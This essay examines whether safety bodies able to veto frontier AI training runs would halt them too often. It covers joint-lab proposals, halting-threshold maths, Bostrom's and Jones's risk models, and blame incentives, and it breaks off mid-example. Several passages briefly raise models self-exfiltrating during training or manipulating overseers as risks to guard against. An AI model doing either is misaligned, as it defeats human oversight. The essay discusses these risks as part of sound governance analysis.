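# Overcaution in safety bodies that can veto AI training

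## What a safety veto over AI training is and why it might be used too often

A safety veto over AI training is a safety body's power to stop the training of an AI model, or to withhold an approval the training needs, without the agreement of the people who run the laboratory. The idea appears in proposals for a joint lab, a laboratory that several states would run together to develop the most capable AI. No joint lab exists as of December 2026, but researchers have drafted fairly detailed plans for one, including voting shares and, in one case, treaty text.

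A body with this power can make two kinds of mistake. It can fail to stop a run that does serious harm (a missed danger), or it can stop a run that would have done no serious harm (a needless halt). Critics expect too many needless halts, because people would blame the body for accidents but rarely for benefits that never arrived.

### What a training run is, and why anyone would stop one

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. During training, computers repeatedly feed the model data, measure how far its output is from the target, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. A frontier training run does this at or near the largest scale anyone has attempted, using many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Developers usually begin with pre-training on an enormous body of text and other data, then move to post-training, where they sharpen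 particular skills and add safety features. Lawmakers tend to define the frontier by the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Under the July 2026 text of one US bill, the FRONTIER Act, anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) counts as a frontier developer, according to the analysis *Congress moves at tech pace*.

During a training run, the software periodically saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights along with whatever else it needs to resume from that point. Engineers mostly use checkpoints to recover from hardware failures, but they also mean that a halt ordered by a safety body need not destroy any work. A lab that stops in March can reload the March checkpoint in April. It still loses a month of staff time, the use of its chips unless someone finds other work for them, and whatever good the model would have done a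 month sooner.

Most product regulation applies at the point of sale, but Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, lists dangers that can arise before any customer uses a model. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people in every cognitive area.) A thief could steal the weights, or the developer's own staff could misuse the model. During training, a capable enough model might copy itself out of the lab's computers or manipulate its overseers. New abilities also sometimes surprise developers, so a test at the end of training may come too late. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) make a similar case in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* by comparing AI to biological weapons, which governments try to control before anyone has engineered one.

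Carpenter and Ezell (2024) point out in *An FDA for AI?* that there is little risk of someone seizing a drug that failed in development and putting it to another use, whereas an unreleased AI model has weights worth stealing. They ask whether regulators should therefore have to approve large training runs, but they don't settle the question.

Some of these dangers, such as a model escaping halfway through training, remain speculative, and Hastings-Woodhouse presents them as possibilities. But concern about the development stage has spread well beyond a few researchers. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Trahan, defines catastrophic risk to cover a model's development and storage as well as its deployment. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a July 2026 statement asking the US government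 to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

### Who could stop a run under the existing proposals

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a project modelled on Intelsat, the intergovernmental organisation that ran a worldwide network of communications satellites. Nine founding countries would own most of the project. Votes would be proportional to equity, and the United States would hold 52%. Most decisions would need a simple majority, but those listed as major, including when to deploy a model and when to release its weights, would need two thirds. Starting or halting a training run is not on that list, so on a plain reading the United States could decide either alone.

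Two other clauses complicate this. Members would have to agree by supermajority on the project's responsible scaling policy, a written commitment about which safeguards must be in place as models grow more capable. If the policy contained conditions for pausing, the smaller members would have had a say in them. The leaders of all the founding countries would also have access to kill switches for the data centres. Forethought wants the switches to guard against an American takeover of the project, not for safety, but they would work whatever the reason for using them. If one country could use them alone, the plan would create nine rather blunt vetoes even though it has no safety body.

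Forethought's proposal would also require members to get the project's approval before training their own models with more than 10^27 operations. The training would need oversight to check that the model was not gaining the ability to meaningfully automate AI research.

MAGIC goes further, since it would be the only institution in the world allowed to train advanced models. Its staff would start from systems at about the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and try to make them provably safe before slowly extending them. They would abort training if they saw signs of dangerous capabilities, and if they could not prove a system safe, they would stop building and wait for new evidence. Somebody would have to decide what counts as proof under this very demanding rule, but Hausenloy and colleagues do not say who inside the lab would apply it.

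Hastings-Woodhouse proposes the most detailed safety procedures, although for a project that belongs to the US government alone, not a joint lab. An act of Congress would create a civilian-led board of technical experts with binding authority to approve or reject the training of a large model at each new level of computing power. The board would also rule at several decision points for each model: before pre-training, after it, before the lab's own staff begin to use the model, and before the model gains access to further systems or data. (Hastings-Woodhouse calls these decision points "checkpoints", a word also used for saved copies of a model.) At each one, the technical teams would present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that it is safe to continue, and a supermajority of the board would have to agree.

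If the voting rule requires a supermajority to approve a training run, a minority can block it. On a nine-member board with a two-thirds rule, four members could block a run that the other five wanted.

Between gates, any member of the technical staff could immediately halt a run through a designated contact, whom the lab would keep away from the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. The halt would need increasingly senior support the longer it lasted, perhaps with a written justification within the hour and escalation to the board and a senior official within several more. The board would decide whether to resume, and the President could also order a halt. Hastings-Woodhouse recognizes that an employee might halt a run to sabotage the project, and offers a weaker version in which staff can only request a pause, but regards giving all technical staff immediate authority as the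 most risk-averse choice. Hastings-Woodhouse also accepts that developers may not be able to make complete safety cases for much more advanced models before training them, and concludes that pauses will probably be necessary.

### Stopping a run and approving one

Hastings-Woodhouse's board would hold two powers that are easy to confuse: the power to stop a training run already under way, and the power to approve or refuse every run before it starts. They differ in what happens when the board does nothing. If a safety body can only stop runs, training continues until it intervenes, but if its approval is required, no run can start until it responds. A slow or understaffed body then blocks work without deciding to.

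Requiring approval for every run can also cause more delay than allowing a safety body only to interrupt runs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab starts twelve large runs a year and the body takes two weeks to approve each one. The waiting adds up to 24 weeks even if the body never refuses. A body that could only interrupt, and that halted one run for six weeks, would cause six weeks of delay. The lab could do other work while it waits for approval, so 24 weeks may overstate the loss. But Carpenter and Ezell note that the main cost of drug approval comes from the experiments a firm must do beforehand, not from the agency's decision.

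A body that approved a dangerous run is probably also easier to blame than one that failed to interrupt it, because its approval is on record and it can't as easily claim that it didn't know.

Members of the US Congress have proposed both forms. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports on a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes one that would require labs to get a permit from a new department to work on "advanced" AI. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), there were three serious frontier AI proposals in Congress as of 4 December 2026. None had become law, and all three would let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before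 release. Under the draft SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once, but most of the act's other measures would be delayed by 18 months.

### The overcaution argument

Any safety body has a halting threshold, which is the probability of serious harm above which it stops a training run, whether or not it writes that threshold down. A body is overcautious if its threshold is lower than the one that would minimise the expected loss to everyone affected.

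1. When the body lets a run continue and the run does serious harm, people see the harm and blame the body.
2. When the body halts a run that would have been harmless, the benefits of that run never appear, so few people notice the loss and almost nobody blames the body for it.
3. Officials want to avoid blame, and this affects what they decide.

Conclusion: the officials will halt runs at too low a probability of harm, and so will block too much.

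People who make this argument about AI usually take it from drug regulation. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said that the Trump administration was considering allowing advanced models to be released only once they were "proven safe", like a drug from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* responds that the FDA is blamed for a drug's unexpected effects but not for the "invisible graveyard" of patients who die while good treatments await approval. It adds that delaying an AI model could do more harm than delaying a drug, because a general-purpose tool might speed up the whole economy. Ross Marchand of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, an advocacy group, makes a similar argument in the Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026), quoting Henry Miller and David Henderson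 on the fearful regulator who demands needless tests "to provide himself with cover should anything go wrong".

The essay replying to Hassett compares the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months an AI model stays current. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the drug figure runs from discovery to registration, so it includes years of laboratory work that would be necessary even without a regulator.

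Both pieces also concern a US agency that approves commercial releases. Applying their argument to a joint lab's training runs strengthens some of its premises and weakens others. The benefits lost to a veto would be even harder to see. Critics of the FDA can point to propranolol, a heart drug that European patients had three years before Americans did, but if a joint lab had a monopoly, as MAGIC would, no other lab could show what a halted run might have produced.

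The halt itself, however, would be visible. The lab's managers and the governments that paid for the chips would know about it the same day. They are powerful and would have a reason to complain, unlike a patient who never hears of the drug that would have helped. Hastings-Woodhouse expects the incentives inside such a project to favor the people with the less conservative view of the risks.

Fear of blame lowers the level of risk at which the body halts training, but this makes the threshold too low only if it would otherwise have been about right or already too low. If pressure from managers and governments would have made the body lax, some fear of blame might bring the threshold closer to the correct level. Counting needless halts doesn't prove overcaution either. If a body stops fifty training runs that each have a 2% chance of catastrophe, an average of 49 of those halts will have been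 needless, but the body may still have been right to stop every run.

### How far the comparison with drug approval holds

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, has examined the analogy to drug approval in work with Ezell. They describe approval regulation as a veto combined with the power to require tests. The regulator uses the test results to decide whether the firm may go ahead, and each power strengthens the other. Firms test more than they otherwise would because the regulator's bar is higher than their own. Some of the delay therefore produces information, a benefit the overcaution argument tends to leave out. Carpenter and Ezell expressly take no position on whether drug approval is optimal.

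Carpenter and Ezell argue that approval works for drugs under conditions that took most of a century to develop. The regulator can identify the product, a molecule, and the firm responsible for it. It can observe development and testing, and it mostly knows which harms to look for. Doctors can define liver damage, for instance, and count cases in samples large enough for ordinary statistics. AI fits these conditions poorly because a developer can alter a model after approval, foreign labs may train out of sight, and nobody has a settled list of the possible harms, let alone their probabilities. Carpenter and Ezell see the greatest obstacles as enforcement and, perhaps more importantly, the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk.

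A joint lab would ease the enforcement problem within the lab, because its safety body would watch only one developer and could see its runs and demand its test results. The measurement problem would remain, and it probably makes fear of blame a stronger influence than it is at the FDA. If an approved training run goes wrong, a board member has much less evidence to defend the decision than a drug reviewer, who can point to clinical trials and a known rate of side effects. Poor measurement also protects an overcautious body from criticism. When no one can estimate the probability of harm, it is hard to show that the probability was too low to justify stopping a run.

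Carpenter (2024) observes in an earlier draft of *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that if the rules cover too many models, inspectors are more likely to miss a real risk because they have less attention to give each one.

Carpenter and Ezell also warn regulators against reasoning from the worst case they can imagine. They argue that being able to imagine a scenario that ends the world does not justify the most restrictive response, and that anyone who imagines one should also ask how people would defend themselves. Carpenter's draft shows that if a regulator naively assigns an infinite or enormous loss to a single imagined event, a model's risks can outweigh any benefit it might bring. A safety body that reasoned this way could halt every training run it reviewed, even if nobody had ever blamed it for anything.

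## Weighing a needless halt against a missed danger

Even when a possible loss is very large, a safety body has to consider how likely it is and what would be given up to prevent it. The body can use these estimates to calculate a threshold for halting training. Much of the disagreement about overcaution is about the numbers used in this calculation.

### The halting threshold

Let p be the probability that a training run does serious harm if it continues, L the loss if that happens, and D the cost of halting a run that would have been harmless. Letting the run continue has an expected loss of pL. Halting it has an expected loss of (1 − p)D, because the halt wastes something only if the run was harmless. So the body should halt when

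pL > (1 − p)D

The two sides are equal at

p* = D / (D + L)

and this p* is the threshold that minimises expected loss. Suppose a needless halt costs $1 billion and a missed danger costs $1 trillion. Then p* is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%, and the body should stop any run with more than about a one in a thousand chance of doing that much harm. If the possible harm were only $9 billion, the threshold would be 10%.

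The threshold depends only on the ratio of D to L, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. With AI, the two probably rise together. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) points out that AI seems most dangerous in the same futures where it raises living standards most. Evidence that a model will be more powerful than expected therefore doesn't show whether the threshold should rise or fall.

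The formula also assumes that a halt prevents all of the harm. If it prevents only half, perhaps because a rival might well build the same system anyway, the body should use half of L, and the threshold in the trillion-dollar example doubles to about 0.2%. A body that fears blame for accidents behaves as if L were larger than it is, which lowers its threshold. Drug regulators face the same trade-off when they decide how much evidence to demand from trials.

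### Why most halts can be needless and still be right

Suppose a joint lab proposes 100 training runs, of which 2 are dangerous, and the safety body tests them all. The test flags 90% of the dangerous runs and, wrongly, 10% of the harmless ones. If the body halts every flagged run, the average result is:

| | Dangerous runs | Harmless runs | All runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Halted | 1.8 | 9.8 | 11.6 |
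| Continued | 0.2 | 88.2 | 88.4 |
| Total | 2 | 98 | 100 |

The body halts about 12 runs, about 84% of them needlessly. The test is still fairly good, since a flag raises the probability of danger from 2% to almost 16%. But harmless runs outnumber dangerous ones by 49 to 1, so wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces a lot of false alarms.

The safety body halts 10% of harmless runs, and 84% of its halts are needless. These two error rates are easy to confuse, but Rava and Gang (2026) explain in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* why limiting one does not limit the other. In their example of disease screening, a clinic can mislabel a large share of the healthy people it classifies even though healthy people make up a small fraction of those it labels ill. The safety body has the opposite problem, with a low error rate among harmless runs and a high one among halts.

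Whether the body should act on its test depends on the costs. Suppose a needless halt costs $1 billion (D) and a missed danger costs $100 billion (L). Following the test then costs about $30 billion on average, of which $9.8 billion comes from needless halts and $20 billion from missed danger. Never halting costs $200 billion, and halting everything costs $98 billion. With these costs, it would be expensive for the body to relax just because 10 of its 12 halts were needless.

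If L is $1 trillion, the body should halt even a run that passes the test, because its 0.23% chance of being dangerous is still above the 0.1% threshold. The body would minimise expected loss by stopping all 100 runs, 98 of them needlessly. Following the test's results makes sense only if a missed danger costs between about 5 and 440 times as much as a needless halt. Below that range the body should let every run proceed, flagged or not, and above it the body should halt them all.

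A body still has no excuse for using a poor test. If a better one flagged only 2% of harmless runs and still caught 90% of dangerous ones, needless halts would fall from about 10 to about 2, with no extra risk.

### Holding a run to gather evidence

The safety body can also halt a run for a few days or weeks while somebody examines the model to find out whether a longer halt is necessary.

Rava and Gang study this third option in general terms. When two groups look alike, even someone who knew the exact statistics of both might be unable to keep both error rates low while ruling on every case. Their classifier can leave uncertain cases undecided so that somebody can assess them further. They tested it on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether criminal defendants will reoffend, with a limit of 25% on each kind of error. A standard method that had to classify everyone typically kept one error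 rate under the limit but left the other well above it. When the classifier could leave people undecided, both rates were typically under the limit.

The value of a hold is the expected loss it avoids. If a run has a 2% chance of danger, D is $1 billion and L is $20 billion, the threshold is 4.8%. Without further evidence, the safety body should therefore let the run continue, at an expected loss of $400 million. If it can hold the run and apply the test from the last example, the expected loss falls to $138 million, made up of $40 million from missed danger and $98 million from needless halts. The hold is worthwhile if it costs less than the difference, $262 million. A lab that rents 100,000 chips at an invented price of $2 an hour each pays $144 million a month, so if idle chips were the only cost, a one-month hold would be worthwhile but a two-month hold would not.

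Evidence has no value here unless some result would change the decision. With L at $1 trillion, the same test is useless, because the body should halt the run whether it passes or fails. If the test caught 99% of dangerous runs, a pass would bring the risk below the threshold, and testing first would save about $680 million compared with halting outright, before counting the cost of the hold. The hold would then make the body less restrictive, because harmless runs that it would otherwise have stopped could go ahead.

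A body could also abuse the third option by holding everything. Rava and Gang warn that a rule may make few errors only because it rarely decides, so they try to leave as few cases undecided as their error limits allow. A safety body that extended every hold would never approve a dangerous run or formally reject a harmless one, but the lab would still lose the benefits of the harmless runs.

### What a halt costs and what it prevents

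Idle chips and staff time are the easiest part of D to measure. The delayed benefits are much harder to value. They are smaller than the full value of the halted model, because people can use the previous model in the meantime and lose only the improvement.

If the run is a step towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), delaying it may lead to deaths that superintelligence would have prevented. The philosopher Nick Bostrom notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that about 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that such a system might cure. That is about 5 million people a month, or 0.064% of a world population of 8 billion. Even if the finished system would end all death the day it arrived, and a one-month halt delayed it by a full month, the halt would save more lives than were lost to the delay if it lowered the chance of human extinction by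 more than about 1 in 1,600. For almost any real training run, a smaller reduction would be enough, because the run would do less good or the halt would cause less delay.

Rivals outside the lab can also add to D, because a halt that lets a less careful developer take the lead may create danger as well as waste money. In the trillion-dollar example, suppose the halt raises the chance that a rival causes the same harm by one percentage point. That adds $10 billion to the cost of halting and raises the threshold from 0.1% to about 1.1%. A joint lab with a global monopoly, like the one described in the MAGIC proposal, would not have this problem unless somebody was training in secret.

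Ending a halt can also be risky. *We're Not Ready*, an essay on pausing and responsible scaling, warns that lifting a badly designed pause might lead to much faster progress and a more intense international race than if there had been no pause. Bostrom describes how this could happen. If chips and algorithms keep improving while training stops, developers can make a sudden leap when it resumes, and society will have had no practice with the models in between.

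L includes everything from stolen weights to human extinction. Economists often value a life by what people pay to avoid small risks of death. Jones uses about $10 million for a 40-year-old American. At that rate, $1 trillion corresponds to 100,000 deaths, which is far short of extinction. Losing the whole US population of about 340 million would be a loss of $3.4 quadrillion. If a needless halt still cost $1 billion, the threshold would then be about one in three million.

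Nobody can estimate the probability of an AI disaster, p, that precisely, so in practice the decision at this scale depends more on how much a particular halt would reduce p than on whether p is above the threshold.

### When a postponement becomes a lasting loss

A short halt only delays the benefits of a run, because the body can reverse a mistaken halt next month and the lab can resume from a checkpoint. Wrongly letting a run continue may do permanent harm, since neither extinction nor a model's escape can be undone. This is a good reason to halt a run when the evidence is poor and more is on the way.

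But a checkpoint preserves the danger along with the benefits. If nobody tests or repairs the model during the halt, the lab resumes the same run that worried the safety body. The simple formula assumes that a halt prevents the harm, but a temporary halt does so only to the extent that people use the time to learn or fix something.

A halted model can also lose its value before training resumes. If a model stays current for 10 to 15 months, as estimated in the essay replying to Hassett, a two-month halt uses up 13% to 20% of its useful life, assuming rivals keep training theirs. After a year, the lab might prefer to start again with better methods, and the old checkpoint would be worth very little. The staff may have left by then, or the member states may have spent the money on something else. Resuming training also can't help anyone who died waiting for a treatment that the halt delayed.

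D should also include the risk that a short halt becomes permanent. Suppose a one-month halt costs $144 million, but there is a 1% chance that it leads the governments to abandon a project worth $100 billion. That chance adds $1 billion to the expected cost, about seven times the direct cost of the halt, and a 10% chance would add $10 billion.

### Bostrom's estimate: accept high risks, but pause late

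Bostrom compares the launch of superintelligence to risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die, and he counts only the interests of people who are alive now. In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, medicine holds everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which works out at about 1,400 years of life. If it fails, everyone dies. Launching raises life expectancy as long as the probability of failure, x, satisfies

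(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% is the same halting threshold, calculated in years of life. Never launching gives up 1,360 years (D), a failed launch loses 40 (L), and 1,360/(1,360 + 40) is 97%. This is much higher than 0.1% mainly because Bostrom's first model compares launching now with never launching. For a month-long halt, D is a tiny fraction of 1,360 years.

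His next model allows waiting. Safety research reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year, while people continue to die at a constant rate. Waiting makes sense as long as the fall in risk saves more expected life than the deaths cost. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reports these best waits, among others:

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
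| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The wait is longest when safety work proceeds at a moderate pace, because waiting achieves little when the work is very slow, and very fast work is soon done.

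These figures are quite sensitive to the assumptions. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 8.1 months. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the wait rises to 2.6 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, the wait drops to zero.

The constant death rate matters even more. An average of 40 years left implies, in this model, that 2.5% of people die each year, or 200 million out of 8 billion. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to only 62 million a year. The model gets the average lifespan right but spreads deaths evenly over time, when in reality they cluster in old age. It therefore overstates deaths in the first years of waiting about threefold. Putting the actual death rate of about 0.8% into his formula lengthens the best wait from 8.1 months to about 11 years. Eleven years is too long, because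 today's population would die faster as it aged, but the best wait would probably still be several years.

Bostrom leaves out everyone not yet born, which also favors speed, and says he will analyze their interests in later work. Anyone who gives weight to future generations will put a much larger L on extinction. Some living people also reject the trade he describes. In his model, older people should generally want an earlier launch because they have less time to wait. Häggström, who is 58, replies in *Full speed ahead* that AI accelerationism is abhorrent in the present circumstances, and he worries about dying in an AI catastrophe before reaching 65. Bostrom allows for such disagreement, since people differ about how dangerous the technology is.

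For a safety body, his more detailed model is the most useful. It separates the period before the dangerous system exists from the period after, when researchers can study it directly. In one scenario the system already exists, and safety work reduces the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for the five years after that, and 2% a year from then on. With a starting risk of 5%, the best pause is 3.6 months, ending when the rate falls to 25%. With a starting risk of 20% or 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years, ending when the rate falls to 5%.

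Bostrom adds safety tests to this model. A system with a 20% chance of causing catastrophe fails a test 20% of the time, and the decision-maker doesn't know the true risk at first. In the scenario above, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. If the third stage of safety work goes twice as fast, testing shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years, while the risk rises slightly, from 15.4% to 16.9%. Expected welfare improves in both cases because the decision-maker can launch early after good results and wait after bad ones, which a fixed delay doesn't allow.

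This favors a body that holds back a finished system over one that stops early training runs, and Bostrom suggests moving quickly towards the capability and then slowing down. But in his model all the danger comes at launch. If a model can escape or be stolen during training, some of the risk comes before the point where he would pause. He also says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

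### Jones's estimate: money does not justify much risk, but longer lives might

Jones supposes that advanced AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year instead of the usual 2%, but carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year of use. He acknowledges that he made up the risk figures. A year of life in the United States is worth about six times a year's consumption. How much risk people should accept then depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

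If the yearly risk of extinction is 1% and γ is 1, society should use the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer and carries a one in three chance of extinction. With γ at 2, it should stop after four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, a difference far smaller than anyone can measure, society should not use the AI at all, even with γ at 1.

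Jones's second model has a single gamble. Everyone dies at once with some probability, and otherwise society enjoys the benefits. The highest acceptable risk is again D/(D + L), where D is what AI would add to human welfare and L is the welfare people would have without it:

| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Unlimited consumption at once | Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
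| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Jones finds the results for low γ unappealing and notes that many economists use values above 1. With γ at 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies a risk of only a few percent, because a person who is already rich gains little from more wealth. Extra years of life don't lose their value in the same way, so if AI doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, a risk of more than one in four becomes acceptable.

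Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With γ at 2 and unlimited consumption, it lowers that risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI does nothing for lifespans, but raises it from about 30% to 91% if AI halves the death rate. Jones and Bostrom therefore agree more than their headline figures suggest. In both models, a large gamble is justified mostly by longer life. A safety body could reasonably ask whether a training run is likely to speed up medicine or only to make people richer.

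These limits, like Bostrom's 97%, apply to a choice between using AI and giving it up for good. Jones acknowledges that it may be better to wait while safety work lowers the risk. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, extends the model to pauses, and in August 2025 reported an error in the code behind its table of best pauses. With the corrected code, pausing for some time is best in some cases. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, weighs the danger of superintelligence against the other dangers people face while waiting for it, and finds that accepting a risk of a few percent could easily be rational. Binder adds that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk, which is a concern if such actors include the governments and managers who would press a safety body to let runs continue.

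In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones later calculated that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per head in the United States. In most of the scenarios he considers, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified, even without counting the benefits to future generations. By that standard, a safety body that occasionally left some chips idle for a month would be cheap, provided that its halts reduced the risk.

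### Barnett's objection: delay costs lives, and a pause may not end

In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Matthew Barnett (2026) argues against the idea that extinction outweighs everything else. That idea owes a lot to an earlier essay by Bostrom, who reasoned that a future in space could hold more than 10^23 human lives, so even a tiny reduction in the chance of extinction matters more than saving billions of people through faster progress. Barnett replies that an asteroid might end intelligent life on Earth, but AI that destroyed humanity would probably build a civilisation of its own. The loss would then be the 8 billion people alive today, which he calls terrible but not astronomical, and it must be weighed against the lives that AI could save.

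Barnett would accept a one-year delay that lowered the chance of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that lowered it by one. Counting deaths supports both judgments. About 170,000 people die each day from all causes, or 62 million a year. Lowering the risk by ten points would save 800 million lives on average, far more than a year's deaths. A one-point reduction would save 80 million, while about 620 million people would die over the decade. (Barnett puts the decade's deaths from disease and ageing at nearly a billion, which leads to the same conclusion.) The break-even point is a reduction of about 0.8 percentage points for each year of delay.

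This count favours the case for speed, because it assumes that AI would prevent every death as soon as it arrived. In a reply to a reader, Barnett himself says that medical progress depends on industries that take time to build, and that more research money in 1925 would not have produced widespread MRI scanners. He uses this to argue that general-purpose AI will help more than specialised medical tools. But if factories and clinics limit how quickly cures arrive, a month's halt in training may delay them by much less than a month.

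Barnett reaches his conclusion partly because he thinks the chance of AI causing extinction is very low and that delay would hardly reduce it. He argues that aircraft, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely and fixed the problems they found. A reader who posts as titotal replies that people do adapt to a technology as it spreads, but points out that this is harder when change is very fast. The historical examples also involve accidents that left plenty of survivors to learn from them. They provide little evidence about accidents that nobody survives, which are the kind a safety body most needs a veto to prevent.

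His other objection is that a pause may never end. In 2023 Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance that governments would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years with no fixed end date. Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear power was supposed to last three months but became part of a plan to close every plant. Other pauses ended, including the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research. Barnett thinks an AI pause would follow the German pattern if governments demanded proof of safety, because he doubts that anyone could supply it within decades. This objection applies to MAGIC's rule that the lab must stop until it can prove a system safe.

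Bostrom has a similar worry and connects it to international bodies. When the launch date comes, those in charge may decide "not today", and then decide the same on the next date. Even consistent people could delay indefinitely if each new group of decision-makers was healthy enough to prefer waiting another few decades. He thinks competition would usually end the delay, but it might not if a single actor was dominant or an international body had broad discretion over timing. A joint lab with a monopoly would fit that description. If the lab had strong rivals, its pause would end once one of them caught up, much as it would for a leading company that used up its lead on extra precautions.

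The danger is easy to overstate for a body that halts individual runs. According to *Pause For Thought*, an overview of a 2023 debate on the subject, the participants couldn't agree on what they meant by a "pause", and a permanent worldwide ban is very different from a six-week hold on one model. Researchers can keep studying a held model, and the body can let the lab train others it considers safe. Barnett said at the time that he was much less sure about brief pauses than about indefinite ones. Whether a hold becomes permanent probably depends a good deal on what happens when nobody acts. Hastings-Woodhouse's emergency halts get harder to prolong over time, whereas a run that needs a supermajority's approval could wait for years.

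## How blame changes a safety body's decisions

The halting threshold D/(D + L) depends on what everyone loses. The officials on a safety body would bear very little of that loss but much of the blame for it. If the blame is out of proportion to the loss, it shifts their threshold above or below the right one.

### The blame threshold

Let a be the blame an official expects after letting through a run that does serious harm, and b the blame for a needless halt. For an official who cared only about blame, a and b take the place of L and D, which gives a personal threshold of

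b / (a + b)

In the trillion-dollar example, a missed danger costs 1,000 times as much as a needless halt, and the correct threshold is 0.1%. If blame matched the loss in both cases, with the cost of a needless halt counted as one unit, a would be 1,000 and b would be 1. Even a completely selfish official would then use the correct threshold.

Now suppose that accidents still draw their full 1,000 units of blame, but needless halts draw only a tenth of the blame they deserve, so b is 0.1. The official's threshold falls to 0.1/1,000.1, or about 0.01%. The official is then overcautious, stopping runs with a one in 10,000 chance of disaster when the limit should be one in 1,000. If needless halts drew no blame, the threshold would be zero.

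Few people care only about blame. An official who gave equal weight to blame and to society's losses would have a threshold of about 0.055%, roughly half the correct one.

The result changes when the possible loss is extremely large, because one person can suffer only so much blame. A disgraced official might lose a career and perhaps go to prison, but the punishment can't be a thousand times worse for 100 million deaths than for 100,000. Suppose blame for an accident stops rising at 1,000 units. For a disaster that killed the whole US population, the correct threshold is about one in 3.4 million, but the official's is still one in 10,000. The official would therefore allow runs up to 340 times riskier than the correct threshold permits. After human extinction, nobody would be left to blame the official. Officials would have a personal reason to prevent extinction because they would die too,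 but one person's death is also a tiny part of the loss.

The formula implies that an official is overcautious only if a/b is greater than L/D, but this is a derivation, not an observation of real officials. With a at 1,000 and b at 0.1, the official is too cautious about disasters that cost less than $10 trillion, such as a data theft, and too lax about bigger ones, such as the end of the world.

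### Leaver's model of regulators who fear criticism

Regulators usually want to do a good job as well as avoid criticism. The economist Clare Leaver quotes a British health service manager who, after nearly 20 years, had no intention of "making a mistake that someone can criticize me on". Her paper *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (2007) works out how this mixture of motives affects decisions. "Minimal squawk" is an older name for regulators doing whatever keeps complaints down.

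The model has three players:

- A firm, such as an electricity company, knows whether its costs are low or high. Both are equally likely.
- A regulator decides whether to be tough on the firm's prices or generous. Toughness is right if costs are low and generosity is right if they are high, but the regulator has only an imperfect signal of the costs. Able regulators get more accurate signals than less able ones, and they know their own ability.
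- An evaluator, who stands for professional peers or future employers, tries to judge whether the regulator is able.

The regulator's payoff is u + δμ. Here u is the satisfaction of making a good decision, which equals W if the decision is right and zero if it is wrong. The term δμ represents reputation, where μ is the probability the evaluator assigns to the regulator being able, and δ is how much the regulator cares about its reputation.

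The firm first announces which of the regulator's mistakes it will publicise. Its best threat is to complain when the regulator is wrongly tough and to keep quiet about generous decisions, even mistaken ones. The regulator then receives the signal and decides. The firm carries out its threat if it applies, and the evaluator forms a view.

An example with invented numbers shows why the threat works. Suppose able regulators read the firm's costs correctly 90% of the time and less able ones 60%. The evaluator thinks half of all regulators are able and expects them all to act on their readings. The evaluator's estimate that a regulator is able rises from 50% to 60% if a tough decision proves right and falls to 20% if it proves wrong. The estimate stays at 50% after a generous decision, because the evaluator learns nothing from it.

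A less able regulator whose signal says that costs are low should be tough. But toughness leads to an average reputation of

0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 20% = 44%

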